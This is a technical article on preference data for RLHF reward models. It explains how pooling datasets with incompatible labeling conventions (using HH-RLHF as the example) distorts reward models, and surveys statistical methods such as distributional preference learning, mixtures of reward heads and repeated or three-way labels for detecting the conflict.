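# Detecting incompatible labeling conventions in pooled preference datasets

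## Preference data, reward models and labeling conventions

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt somebody judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these data to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The judgments usually come from many people. A developer may merge several public datasets, hire a second labeling company or rewrite the instructions partway through labeling, and each of these steps can introduce a different rule for what makes a response better. Where two rules require opposite labels, the reward model is trained on contradictory examples, and the merged file seldom shows which rule produced each label.

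### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) treats this structure as the minimum common to all preference datasets, which otherwise differ widely in subject, size and collection method. A reward model is typically a pretrained language model adapted to output a number, written r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x.

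Annotators supply choices, never scores, so training needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). For two responses A and B to the same prompt it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

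If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) = 1 / 1.427, or about 70%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward score has no meaning by itself. For example, scores of 3.00 and 2.15 give the same probability as scores of 0.85 and 0.

Training consists of adjusting the scores until the labels in the dataset look as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

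−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and the developer minimizes its average over all pairs. Take the gap of 0.85 again. A label in favor of A costs −ln 0.70, or 0.36; a label in favor of B costs about 1.2. The slope of the loss gives the strength with which each label pulls on the gap: 0.30 toward widening it for a label that favors A, 0.70 toward narrowing it for one that favors B. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B on comparable pairs, the pulls cancel (70 × 0.30 = 30 × 0.70 = 21) and the gap settles at 0.85. The arithmetic comes out the same whether those 30 labels were slips of the mouse or the considered verdicts of people with another rule.

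Giving each response a single score also puts the responses to a prompt in a single order. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the textbook case that no set of scores can reproduce, because each option beats one rival and loses to the other. A related problem arises when two groups of annotators rank the same responses in opposite orders. Each group may be consistent, but no single ranking fits both.

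### Conventions, the target standard and the conflict region

A labeling convention is the rule, written or tacit, that determines which response counts as better for a group of labels. The guidelines might include a written convention such as "Prefer the more complete answer", while one vendor's staff might also have a tacit convention of marking down any reply that opens with an apology. The target standard is the convention that the developer wants the reward model to learn. No group in the pool is guaranteed to have followed it.

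The conflict region of two labeling conventions is the set of response pairs they label oppositely, and it is often small. Suppose one guideline favors the more complete answer and another favors the shortest sufficient answer. Annotators following either guideline will pick a correct response over an incorrect one. They disagree only when both responses are correct and one is, say, three times as long. Similarly, annotators who reward assistance and those who reward caution disagree about whether a model should refuse a lock-picking question, but not a request for a cake recipe.

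Labeling conventions can also differ in how they treat jokes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives AI judges different written instructions for different datasets. On harmlessness data, the judge decides whether a response is offensive, assists a dangerous act or gives sensitive advice carelessly. On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers, it predicts which answer readers would upvote, and the instructions note that people also upvote what entertains them. A mildly offensive joke could win under the Reddit instructions and lose under the harmlessness ones, but a dull, correct answer would beat a dull, cruel one under either.

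A small conflict region is easy to miss. Suppose two conventions agree on 940 of 1,000 pairs and give opposite labels on the other 60, and 30% of the labels, spread evenly across the pairs, come from the convention that the developer does not want. Only 18 labels are then wrong by the target standard, so 98.2% are correct. Within the conflict region, however, 30% of the labels are wrong, and those 60 pairs may be the only data on refusals in the set.

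### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

The running example is HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic; HH stands for helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two candidate responses, and the conversation continued from that response. On the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. On the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* response.

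A raw pick therefore meant "better" in one task and "worse" in the red-teaming task, so the red-team picks had to be reversed before the two sets could be combined. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain that they trained the reward model to predict which response the red-teamers had found less harmful, so a lower score means a more harmful response. In the released data, the "chosen" response in a harmlessness pair is accordingly the one the red-teamer did not pick.

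Bai and colleagues state explicitly that they asked red-teamers to choose the more harmful response, because they wanted them to be able to exploit the models fully. When Anthropic tried asking for the least harmful response instead, workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused and chose wrongly. Later accounts describe the instruction less clearly. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, says the worker labels the response "deemed more helpful or harmless", which a newcomer would naturally take to mean the less harmful response. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, says in one passage that workers were asked for the more harmful response and in another that they were asked for the less harmful one.

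Nor is the dataset an even split, although people often describe it as one. Bai and colleagues collected it in three tranches:

| Tranche | Models that produced the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Early model without RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Same model, with a reward model selecting the best of several drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
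| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Only the base tranche is split almost evenly. Across all three tranches, 118,000 of the 162,000 comparisons are about helpfulness, which matches the share of about 73% that Chehbouni and colleagues found in the released file.

A "chosen" label in the harmlessness portion is also weak evidence that the response was good. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of its chosen conversations. In 11.8%, the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. A helpfulness annotator would have little reason to prefer nonsense to a real answer, so many of these pairs are good candidates for the conflict region.

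The size of that region is hard to determine from the data. It is narrower than the two names suggest, at least in the written instructions, because Anthropic's detailed helpfulness instructions also called for politely refusing highly inappropriate requests. The rules can still conflict on less extreme requests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reproduces a prompt that asks how much alcohol a person can drink per day. A figure with a caution is the more helpful reply, but an annotator who looks only at harm could well favor an evasion. The two groups also rarely faced the same prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness portion, piracy, relationships and alcohol in the other, and almost no topic in common. The conflict is therefore mostly in how each rule would label the other's pairs. It is severe there, since reward models that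 Bai and colleagues trained on one portion alone did worse than chance on the other.

The target standard may differ from both. Bai and colleagues said they would have liked a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Red-teamers who always steered toward the worse response produced few examples of this behavior, so a model could learn from their labels what to avoid but very little about how to refuse well.

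### Other reasons why labels disagree

Two labels can point in opposite directions without any difference in convention, and the remedies differ, so the causes need separating.

Random labeling errors do not depend on what a pair is about. An annotator comparing two recipes might click the wrong button but would click the right one the next day. Shen and colleagues simulate such errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability on every pair. Labels from a rival convention are instead reversed on almost every pair inside the conflict region and match elsewhere. The red-teamers who lost track of which response to pick are an intermediate case. They meant to follow the rule, so their labels were errors, but the errors ran in a consistent direction and would look much like a rival convention in the data.

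Annotators who follow the same rule can still disagree when a prompt is ambiguous, because they interpret it differently. For example, when comparing two replies to "Tell me about Mercury", one annotator may think of the planet and another of the metal. Rewording the prompt removes this disagreement, but changing the guidelines would not.

Rewording does not remove differences in taste. If one annotator likes birthday poems to rhyme and another does not, both will give the same answers next month. Conflicting conventions also produce this kind of persistent disagreement, meaning disagreement that remains when the same people are asked again. The usual distinction is that taste belongs to a person and a convention to a group, but it becomes less clear when a few people produce most of the data. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data when Bai and colleagues first checked,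 and about 50 of some 300 workers accounted for 80% of the attacks in the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues. At such volumes, one worker's preference for long answers can affect a reward model just as a guideline would. Whether to call that preference taste or a rival convention then depends largely on whether the target standard takes a position on length.

Comparing annotators' labels with one another cannot reveal a bias that all of them share, because it produces no disagreement. Anthropic warned its helpfulness workers that the assistant had no internet access and often invented web links, yet Bai and colleagues found that the workers often preferred responses with dead links. If all annotators do this, their labels agree with one another but depart from the target standard. To detect such a bias, the developer needs an anchor set, a small set of pairs that somebody has labeled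 carefully under the written standard.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. Mistakes, unclear prompts, differences in taste, the workers' shared habits and a different idea of "helpful" could each account for part of the disagreement, and an agreement rate cannot separate these causes.

### How conventions lose their tags

A source is a recorded origin of labels, such as a dataset, a vendor, a guideline version or a collection period. This record is most often lost when sources are merged. *Preference learning in shades of gray* describes HH-RLHF as 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs with the responses marked "chosen" and "rejected". A reward model trained on that file gets no information about which question the annotator was answering. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*,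 call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model as input. The labeling objective in HH-RLHF is one of their examples. Researchers can still recover the source of these labels because the two portions of HH-RLHF are available separately, but a developer who adds more datasets may not be able to do the same. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (public votes between two chatbots) and Community Alignment differ in annotation setting, users and conversations. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that arena votes do not favor polite responses the way other human feedback does.

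Guidelines also change during collection. Partway through the HH-RLHF project, Anthropic messaged its regular workers new ideas for red-teaming, including treating factual inaccuracy as harmful. Workers who did so were then applying a broader definition of harm. In the red-team task, they might previously have chosen arbitrarily between two confident medical answers, one accurate and one not, but would now judge the inaccurate one more harmful. Without dates on the labels, users of the dataset can't tell which definition a worker was applying.

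Labeling conventions also differ between vendors. Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, which paid by the task, and Upwork, which paid by the hour. During the online tranche, only the Upwork workers could edit responses. When they did, Anthropic assumed the edit was better and stored it as the winner over the original. These pairs, which Bai and colleagues put at less than 10% of the online data, therefore follow a different labeling rule from the rest.

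Asking annotators to rate responses rather than rank them can act as an unstated labeling convention. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) examined cases in which annotators preferred one response when ranking a pair but gave the other a higher score when rating each separately. Explanations for ratings tended to name a single fault, such as an ignored instruction, while explanations for rankings compared the two responses at more length. A developer who converts ratings into pairs and adds them to direct comparisons is therefore mixing two ways of judging responses.

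AI judges complicate the pool further. *Constitutional AI* used no human labels for harm, but the helpfulness feedback behind its starting models came from people. An AI judge's labeling convention is written in its prompt, so keeping the prompt also keeps the tag that identifies the convention. People who interpret the same instructions differently leave no such record. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that they may be labeling for different objectives without anyone noticing, in which case no tag ever existed.

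## What a reward model learns from pooled conventions, and a first screen

A reward model trained on a merged file gives each response one score, so training resolves every conflict between the labeling conventions in the file. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses to a prompt by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other candidates, taken over all the labels in the pool.

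### The Borda count theorem

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock and there are three candidate replies: full instructions (comply), general advice without the steps (partial help) and a refusal (refuse). Sixty percent of the labels follow a convention that ranks comply first, then partial help, then refuse. The other 40% follow one that ranks partial help first, then refuse, then comply. Each cell gives the share of labels that favor the row's reply over the column's.

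| Reply | Against comply | Against partial help | Against refuse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Partial help | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Refuse | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Partial help comes first, even though 60% of the labels favor comply over it. If partial help is removed from the candidates, comply wins by 0.6 to 0.4. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with five people choosing colors, to show that Borda count can reflect a group's preferences poorly. A developer might like this outcome, since nobody ranks partial help last. But nobody chose the outcome in a guideline, and partial help wins only because it happened to be among the replies compared.

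*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this by setting the slope of the loss to zero. At that point, the average win probability that the model predicts for each response must equal that response's average win rate in the labels. Predicted win probabilities rise with the score, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

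In the example, the trained reward model scores partial help at 0, comply at −0.31 and refuse at −1.55. These scores imply that comply beats partial help 42% of the time (60% in the labels), comply beats refuse 78% of the time (60% in the labels) and partial help beats refuse 82% of the time (100% in the labels). Comply's two predicted win rates average 60%, which matches the labels, but each of the three predictions is off by about 18 points. No other set of scores would remove these errors, and a screen can check for them, among other things.

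The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a score that training can set freely for each response, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the ranking may differ from Borda count if some pairs are compared more often than others. In HH-RLHF, a prompt usually has only one pair of responses, so the reward model has to generalize from similar prompts. For such data, the theorem indicates the direction of the compromise, but the exact scores depend on the network.

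Borda count also depends on how many versions of each reply the pool contains. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce the same answer in different words. If we add three paraphrases of partial help to the example, and labels split evenly between any two versions, each version's average falls to (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.58. Comply still averages 0.6, so it now ranks first even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

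Preprocessing can also change the winner. Many developers who collect several labels per pair keep only the majority label. This replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks a response by how many opponents it beats by a majority. Comply wins because it beats both of its opponents 60 to 40, and the file no longer records the 40% of labels that went the other way. Anyone who plans to screen for conflicting conventions should therefore keep the individual labels.

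Comparisons don't record how much is at stake, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which response A is worth 0 to everybody, while B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In a second case, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. On average, B is better than A in the first case and worse in the second, but both produce a 50–50 split of labels. In the lock-picking example, the cautious 40% might regard compliance as dangerous while the others regard a refusal as a mild nuisance. The labels would be the same if the stakes were reversed.

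Random variation does less damage than a rival convention. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden influences on judgments have the same, reasonably behaved distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average value. Annotators who are equally hasty about everything roughly meet this condition, but a rival convention does not because its effect is concentrated on the responses in the conflict region.

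### Pooled labels and jailbreaks in HH-RLHF

To see what pooling does, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three standard reward models on HH-RLHF: one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. All three were built on LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers then used the models to score 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful ("jailbroken") reply.

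| Training labels | Jailbroken reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Helpfulness accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the response that annotators had found more helpful, so 49.5% is no better than chance. Pooling lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 points compared with training on helpfulness labels alone. The pooled model also favored the harmful reply in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the harmlessness model. These results are for one small model and for replies from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude. They cover only reward scores, since the researchers did not use the scores to train chatbots.

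The researchers created part of the conflict by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labeled under the original objective, it matched the human labels 63% of the time. They relabeled the data because red-team prompts look so different from ordinary requests that, on the original labels, the reward model could infer the objective from the prompt and apply the matching rule. A developer who pools two sources with different prompts may likewise see little sign of a conflict during training and run into it later, on prompts that resemble both.

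### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect such conflicts. A DPL reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The model treats a response's score as a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, as though each draw came from a different annotator or rule. Response A wins if its draw is higher than B's. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B², which gives

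P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The loss for a label that favors A is −log of this probability.

Suppose a jailbroken reply A has mean 1 and a safe reply B has mean 0. If both have a spread of 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time, and the loss is 0.08 on a label for A and 2.5 on a label for B. Raising A's spread to 2 lowers the prediction to 69%, and the losses become 0.38 and 1.2. A wider spread can therefore lower the total loss when labels conflict. A smaller gap between the means can do the same, since cutting A's mean to 0.34 and leaving both spreads at 0.5 also gives 69%. Only comparisons with other responses can give one solution a lower loss than the other.

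For a whole dataset, DPL yields an explained-variance measure:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

If the means have a variance of 0.9 across responses and s² averages 0.8, r² is 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.53. The model then attributes the other 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context. In a categorical version, the network assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores between 0 and 1, and A's chance of winning is the total probability of the combinations in which A has the higher score, with ties counting half. The two versions gave these r² values on HH-RLHF:

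| Training labels | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions have their lowest value on the pooled labels. But 0.53 is the pooled figure for one version and the harmlessness-only figure for the other, so a fixed threshold can't identify mixed pools. The researchers could interpret the drop because they could train on each objective separately.

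The spread can also change which reply scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by its 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of its draws fall below. For a normal distribution with mean μ and spread s, this is μ − 2.33s. The jailbroken reply, with mean 1 and spread 2, then scores −3.7, while the safe reply, with mean 0 and spread 0.5, scores −1.2.

When scored by their means, the DPL models favored the jailbroken reply in 30.5% of pairs (mean and variance) and 32.1% (categorical), compared with 25.1% for the standard pooled model. Scoring by the low quantile cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.4% and 66.2%, about two points below the standard pooled model. On 187 pairs, the mean-and-variance model's improvement over the standard model amounts to nine pairs and could easily be chance. The categorical model's improvement amounts to 22 pairs,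 which is harder to attribute to chance.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, reprint these DPL figures beside the 15.0% that their own method reached, so their table is not a replication. They also point out that DPL estimates how much judgments of each response vary but does not record which judgments belong together. If one group likes replies A and C and another likes B and D, DPL gives all four a wide spread and does not link A to C. They consider this harmless for fine-tuning chatbots, but it is a drawback when trying to find the subset of labels that follows a convention.

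### MiCRo and the mixture of reward heads

A mixture model can keep that link. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each label comes from one of K groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. They first prove a lower bound on the error of a single Bradley-Terry model. For one pair it reads

average loss ≥ 2ρK × Var(p₁, …, p_K) + H

Here p_k is the probability that group k prefers A, every group supplies at least a share ρ of the labels, and H is the randomness (entropy) that remains within the groups. For comply against partial help, there are two groups, and the smaller supplies 40% of the labels, so ρ is 0.4. The probabilities are 1 and 0, and their variance is 0.25. Each group always gives the same label, so H is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.4. The best single prediction, 60%, has an average loss of 0.67.

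The proof shows that the loss is at least the squared distance between the prediction and each group's probability, p_k, and one prediction can't be close to every p_k if they are far apart. The published theorem first averages each p_k over many pairs. This requires a fixed order within pairs, such as the fuller reply first, because in random order every group's average is 50% and the variance term is zero.

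A mixture does not necessarily do better, because the bound applies to any model that makes one prediction per pair for all groups, including a mixture that has no information about the annotator. Such a mixture also has a loss of 0.67 if it predicts 60%. Several heads can beat one if the context reveals which group applies, or if no single set of scores can reproduce the pooled win rates. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), a single set of scores suffices exactly when the odds of A beating B equal a number for A divided by a number for B. The odds around any loop of responses must then multiply to 1. They don't in the lock-picking example, where partial help beats refuse every time. When the condition fails, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the pooled win rates.

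MiCRo's mixture has the form

P(A preferred to B) = Σ w_k(x) × σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

Each r_k is a reward head, a small output layer on top of a shared, frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. A second small network, the router, sets the weights w_k from the prompt. Training minimizes −log of this probability, plus a penalty that discourages the router from relying on a single head. The heads can specialize because a label that one head already predicts well has little effect on the others. If a head trained alone gives a label a probability of 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to each of its scores has magnitude 0.90. With a second, equally weighted head that gives the label 0.9, the gradient for the first head falls to 0.09, so the first head can keep a different ranking.

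A second training stage adjusts the router to context, such as an instruction to be concise. For each example, the Hedge algorithm multiplies every head's weight by exp(−loss/τ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two heads start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the example's label, then with τ = 1 their new weights are two thirds and one third. Shen, Yao and colleagues used a τ of 0.001 or less, which shifts nearly all the weight to the head with the lowest loss. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context, using 50 examples per attribute.

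Their training data came from HelpSteer2, with ratings on five attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and RPR, with nine criteria such as humor and scientific rigor. Every attribute supplied its own preference pairs. The researchers left out pairs on which all attributes agreed and merged the rest without tags, so this conflict was built in as well. Picking the best head for each attribute gave an average accuracy of 92.1% on RPR, against 65.9% for a single head, and 81.1% against 76.3% on HelpSteer2. That comparison flatters the mixture, because it uses the test answers to pick the heads. With the router choosing the weights, the gains were smaller:

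| Training data | Test data | One head | Fixed weights | MiCRo with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The bottom row is the closest to a developer's situation. Preference-700K merges eight public datasets, including HH-RLHF, and there the mixture gained only one point. But the test criteria were RPR's, so a conflict such as one over refusals could have gone unnoticed.

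The results for individual heads are more informative than the averages. On RPR, head 4 agreed with 100% of the clarity labels and 28% of the linguistic creativity labels, while head 1 agreed with 9% and 90%, respectively. Guessing would give about 50% on a two-way choice, so head 1's 9% means it was ranking the clarity pairs backwards. On HelpSteer2, no head fell below 55% on any attribute, which suggests differences of emphasis more than opposite rules.

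### Running the screen

To screen an anonymous pool, the developer sets aside some prompts with all their pairs, so that no prompt appears in both training and test data. They train a single Bradley-Terry head, mixtures with two, three and five heads, and a DPL model on the remaining data, all on the same base model, and compare the average loss on the held-out labels. In the lock-picking example, with the three pairs equally common, one head has a loss of 0.56 per label and two heads have 0.45, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

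Real gaps will be smaller because conflict regions are small. If pairs in these regions make up 6% of the data and the models perform equally well elsewhere, a gap of 0.11 shrinks to less than 0.007. If the difference in loss between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, the developer would need about 3,600 held-out pairs for the gap to reach two standard errors. Calculating the gap separately by topic reduces this dilution.

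Carelessness can open a gap as well. Suppose every annotator ranks A over B over C but clicks the wrong button on 10% of pairs, so that each pair splits 90 to 10. One head cannot reproduce this, because score differences add up along the chain: it predicts 84% for A over B and for B over C, but 96% for A over C. Two heads can, if one reverses the other and has a weight of 10%, and the loss falls from 0.349 to 0.325. A fairer opponent for the mixture is a single head with an error rate ε:

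P(A preferred to B) = (1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × (1 − σ(gap)), where gap = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If several heads still do better, the developer should look at where they differ. Random error produces a head that reverses another on every topic, with a small and steady weight, whereas a rival convention would produce heads that agree on some topics, such as cake recipes, and reverse each other on others, such as lock-picking. For a first guess at the conflict region, the developer can list the held-out pairs on which one head gives A at least 80% and another gives it at most 20%. The developer should also read the responses with the widest DPL spreads, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend. The exact number of heads is not critical if there are enough of them. Shen, Yao and colleagues found that too few heads hurt accuracy while extra ones mostly duplicated others, and they suggest merging heads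 whose predictions are highly correlated.

The pool may still mix conventions even if one head does as well as several. When each prompt has only one pair, two conventions can produce a 60–40 split in the labels that a single score difference of 0.41 reproduces exactly.

The developer needs a reference value for r². One way to get it is to keep all the prompts and responses, replace every label with a random one generated by the single head with its error rate, and train DPL again. The new r² estimates what the value would be if one convention and random error explained all the labels. If r² on the real labels is well below that, the difference is worth following up.

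### Why a low r² is only a hint

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise labels cannot fully determine the means and spreads, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and spreads by the same number, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Neither change affects r², which is a ratio of variances. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the predictions unchanged, and this does affect r². Suppose each prompt has two responses with means of 0 and 1 and s² of 0.5. The variance of the means is 0.25, and r² is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. Shifting each prompt's means by a constant, where the constants have a variance of 1 across prompts, raises r² to 1.25 / 1.75 = 0.71 with the same labels. Subtracting each prompt's average from its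 responses' means before calculating r² prevents this.

Even a correctly calculated r² isn't enough to identify why labels contradict each other. Wider spreads can account for contradictions of any origin, including careless clicks, a second guideline, or forced choices between responses an annotator finds equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats the difference between such forced choices and lasting disagreement as a question of what can be identified from the labels at all. The spread is also an unreliable guide to individual pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a model trained with the mean-and-variance loss on two datasets with several annotators per pair. The model identified pairs with strong disagreement only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.549 and 0.573 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

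## What anonymous labels cannot show, and what to record

Even a better model than those in the first screen may not reveal why labels contradict one another, because some explanations predict exactly the same labels. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would always distinguish its possible values. The source of the contradictions is not identifiable from a merged file with one anonymous choice per pair. They could come from two opposed conventions or from one convention that people applied carelessly. A few additions to the data make the source identifiable, and some of them take almost no effort.

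### Opposed conventions and noise can produce the same labels

The shortest proof comes from Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They describe each response by a list of features, such as length and caution, and assume that an annotator's score for it is a weighted sum of those features. The list of weights, β, differs from person to person. Suppose half the annotators have weights β and the other half have −β, so that one half dislikes whatever the other half likes. If d is the difference between the features of A and B, then

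P(A preferred to B) = ½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair splits 50–50, whatever the responses are. The labels would look the same if both halves felt ten times as strongly, or if nobody cared and everyone tossed a coin. Collecting more of them would not help.

An even split is a special case, but unequal groups partly cancel in the same way. With 70% of annotators at β and 30% at −β,

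0.7σ(β·d) + 0.3σ(−β·d) = 0.4σ(β·d) + 0.6 × ½

The right-hand side describes a pool in which 40% of annotators hold the majority view and 60% guess. The left-hand side is also the formula for a single reward head with a 30% error rate, the baseline that the mixture had to outperform in the first screen. A rival convention, guessing by 60% of annotators, and a 30% error rate therefore fit the labels equally well on every pair.

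Real conventions usually conflict only on some topics, such as lock-picking, and a screen can find these topics. Within such a topic, however, the cause of disagreement is still ambiguous, because annotators may be following different conventions or may find refusals harder to judge than recipes.

### A choice among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues also point to a remedy, which is to ask each annotator for the best of three responses. For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have length values of −1, 0 and 1, and half the annotators put a weight of 2 on length while the other half put −2. When the two groups are pooled, every two-way comparison among these answers splits 50–50. In the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score (here, weight times length), so annotators who like length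 pick the long answer 87% of the time and the medium one 12%. The other half pick the short answer 87% of the time and the medium one 12%. The pooled choices are therefore 44% long, 12% medium and 44% short, whereas indifferent annotators would pick each answer a third of the time. Weights of 1 and −1 would also split every two-way comparison evenly, but the three-way choices would be 38%, 24% and 38%, so these choices also reflect how strongly the two groups disagree.

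The general result is a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues carry over to preference data. With unlimited annotators, one choice from each is enough to recover the whole distribution of β, under these conditions:

- Scores are linear in the features, and choices follow the formula above with at least three alternatives.
- The distribution of β does not have overly heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
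- The features vary freely in every direction around zero, so the data include, for example, long cautious answers as well as long reckless ones.
- An annotator's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses on their screen.

HH-RLHF would fail the last condition even if it had three-way choices, because the helpfulness workers and the red-teamers wrote different kinds of prompts. A developer who wants to use the theorem has to assign prompts to annotators at random.

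The researchers tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice among phrases from a personality test. The researchers then used EM-DPO, a method that groups annotators and trains a language model for each group, and scored each personality by its best-matching model. With two-way choices, accuracy on the opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0%. Three-way choices raised both to 58.4%, still well below the 76.0% and 77.3% reached by models trained on plentiful data labeled with the true personalities. Even when preferences are identifiable in principle, a limited sample may not be enough to recover them.

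Many two-way choices from one person can also determine that person's β if the comparisons are diverse enough, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. For a reward head with 4,000 input features, each annotator would have to judge at least 4,000 different comparisons, and judge each more than once, because the calculation uses choice probabilities.

### Asking the same person again

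*What Does Disagreement Mean?* drops the assumptions about features and scores and looks at one pair at a time. For each annotator, let m be the chance of picking A minus the chance of picking B if they could be asked about the same pair many times. An annotator who always picks A has m = 1, and one who picks by coin toss has m = 0. The mean of m over annotators is μ, the average preference, and the variance of m is τ, which measures persistent disagreement. The share of answers in which the annotator has no preference and chooses only because the form requires it is α.

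Single anonymous labels determine only μ. If 70% of labels favor A, then μ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The paper proves that α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α, without affecting the labels. For any two explanations in that range, a test that uses only these labels will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

A second label from the same person narrows the range. An annotator's two labels differ with probability (1 − m²)/2, while labels from two different annotators differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Averaging the first expression over annotators and subtracting it from the second gives

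disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2

Here are four pools that all produce a 70–30 split:

| Annotators | Two people differ | One person differs when asked again | No preference, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |
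| 70% pick A 86% of the time, 30% pick A 33% of the time | 42% | 30% | 0% |

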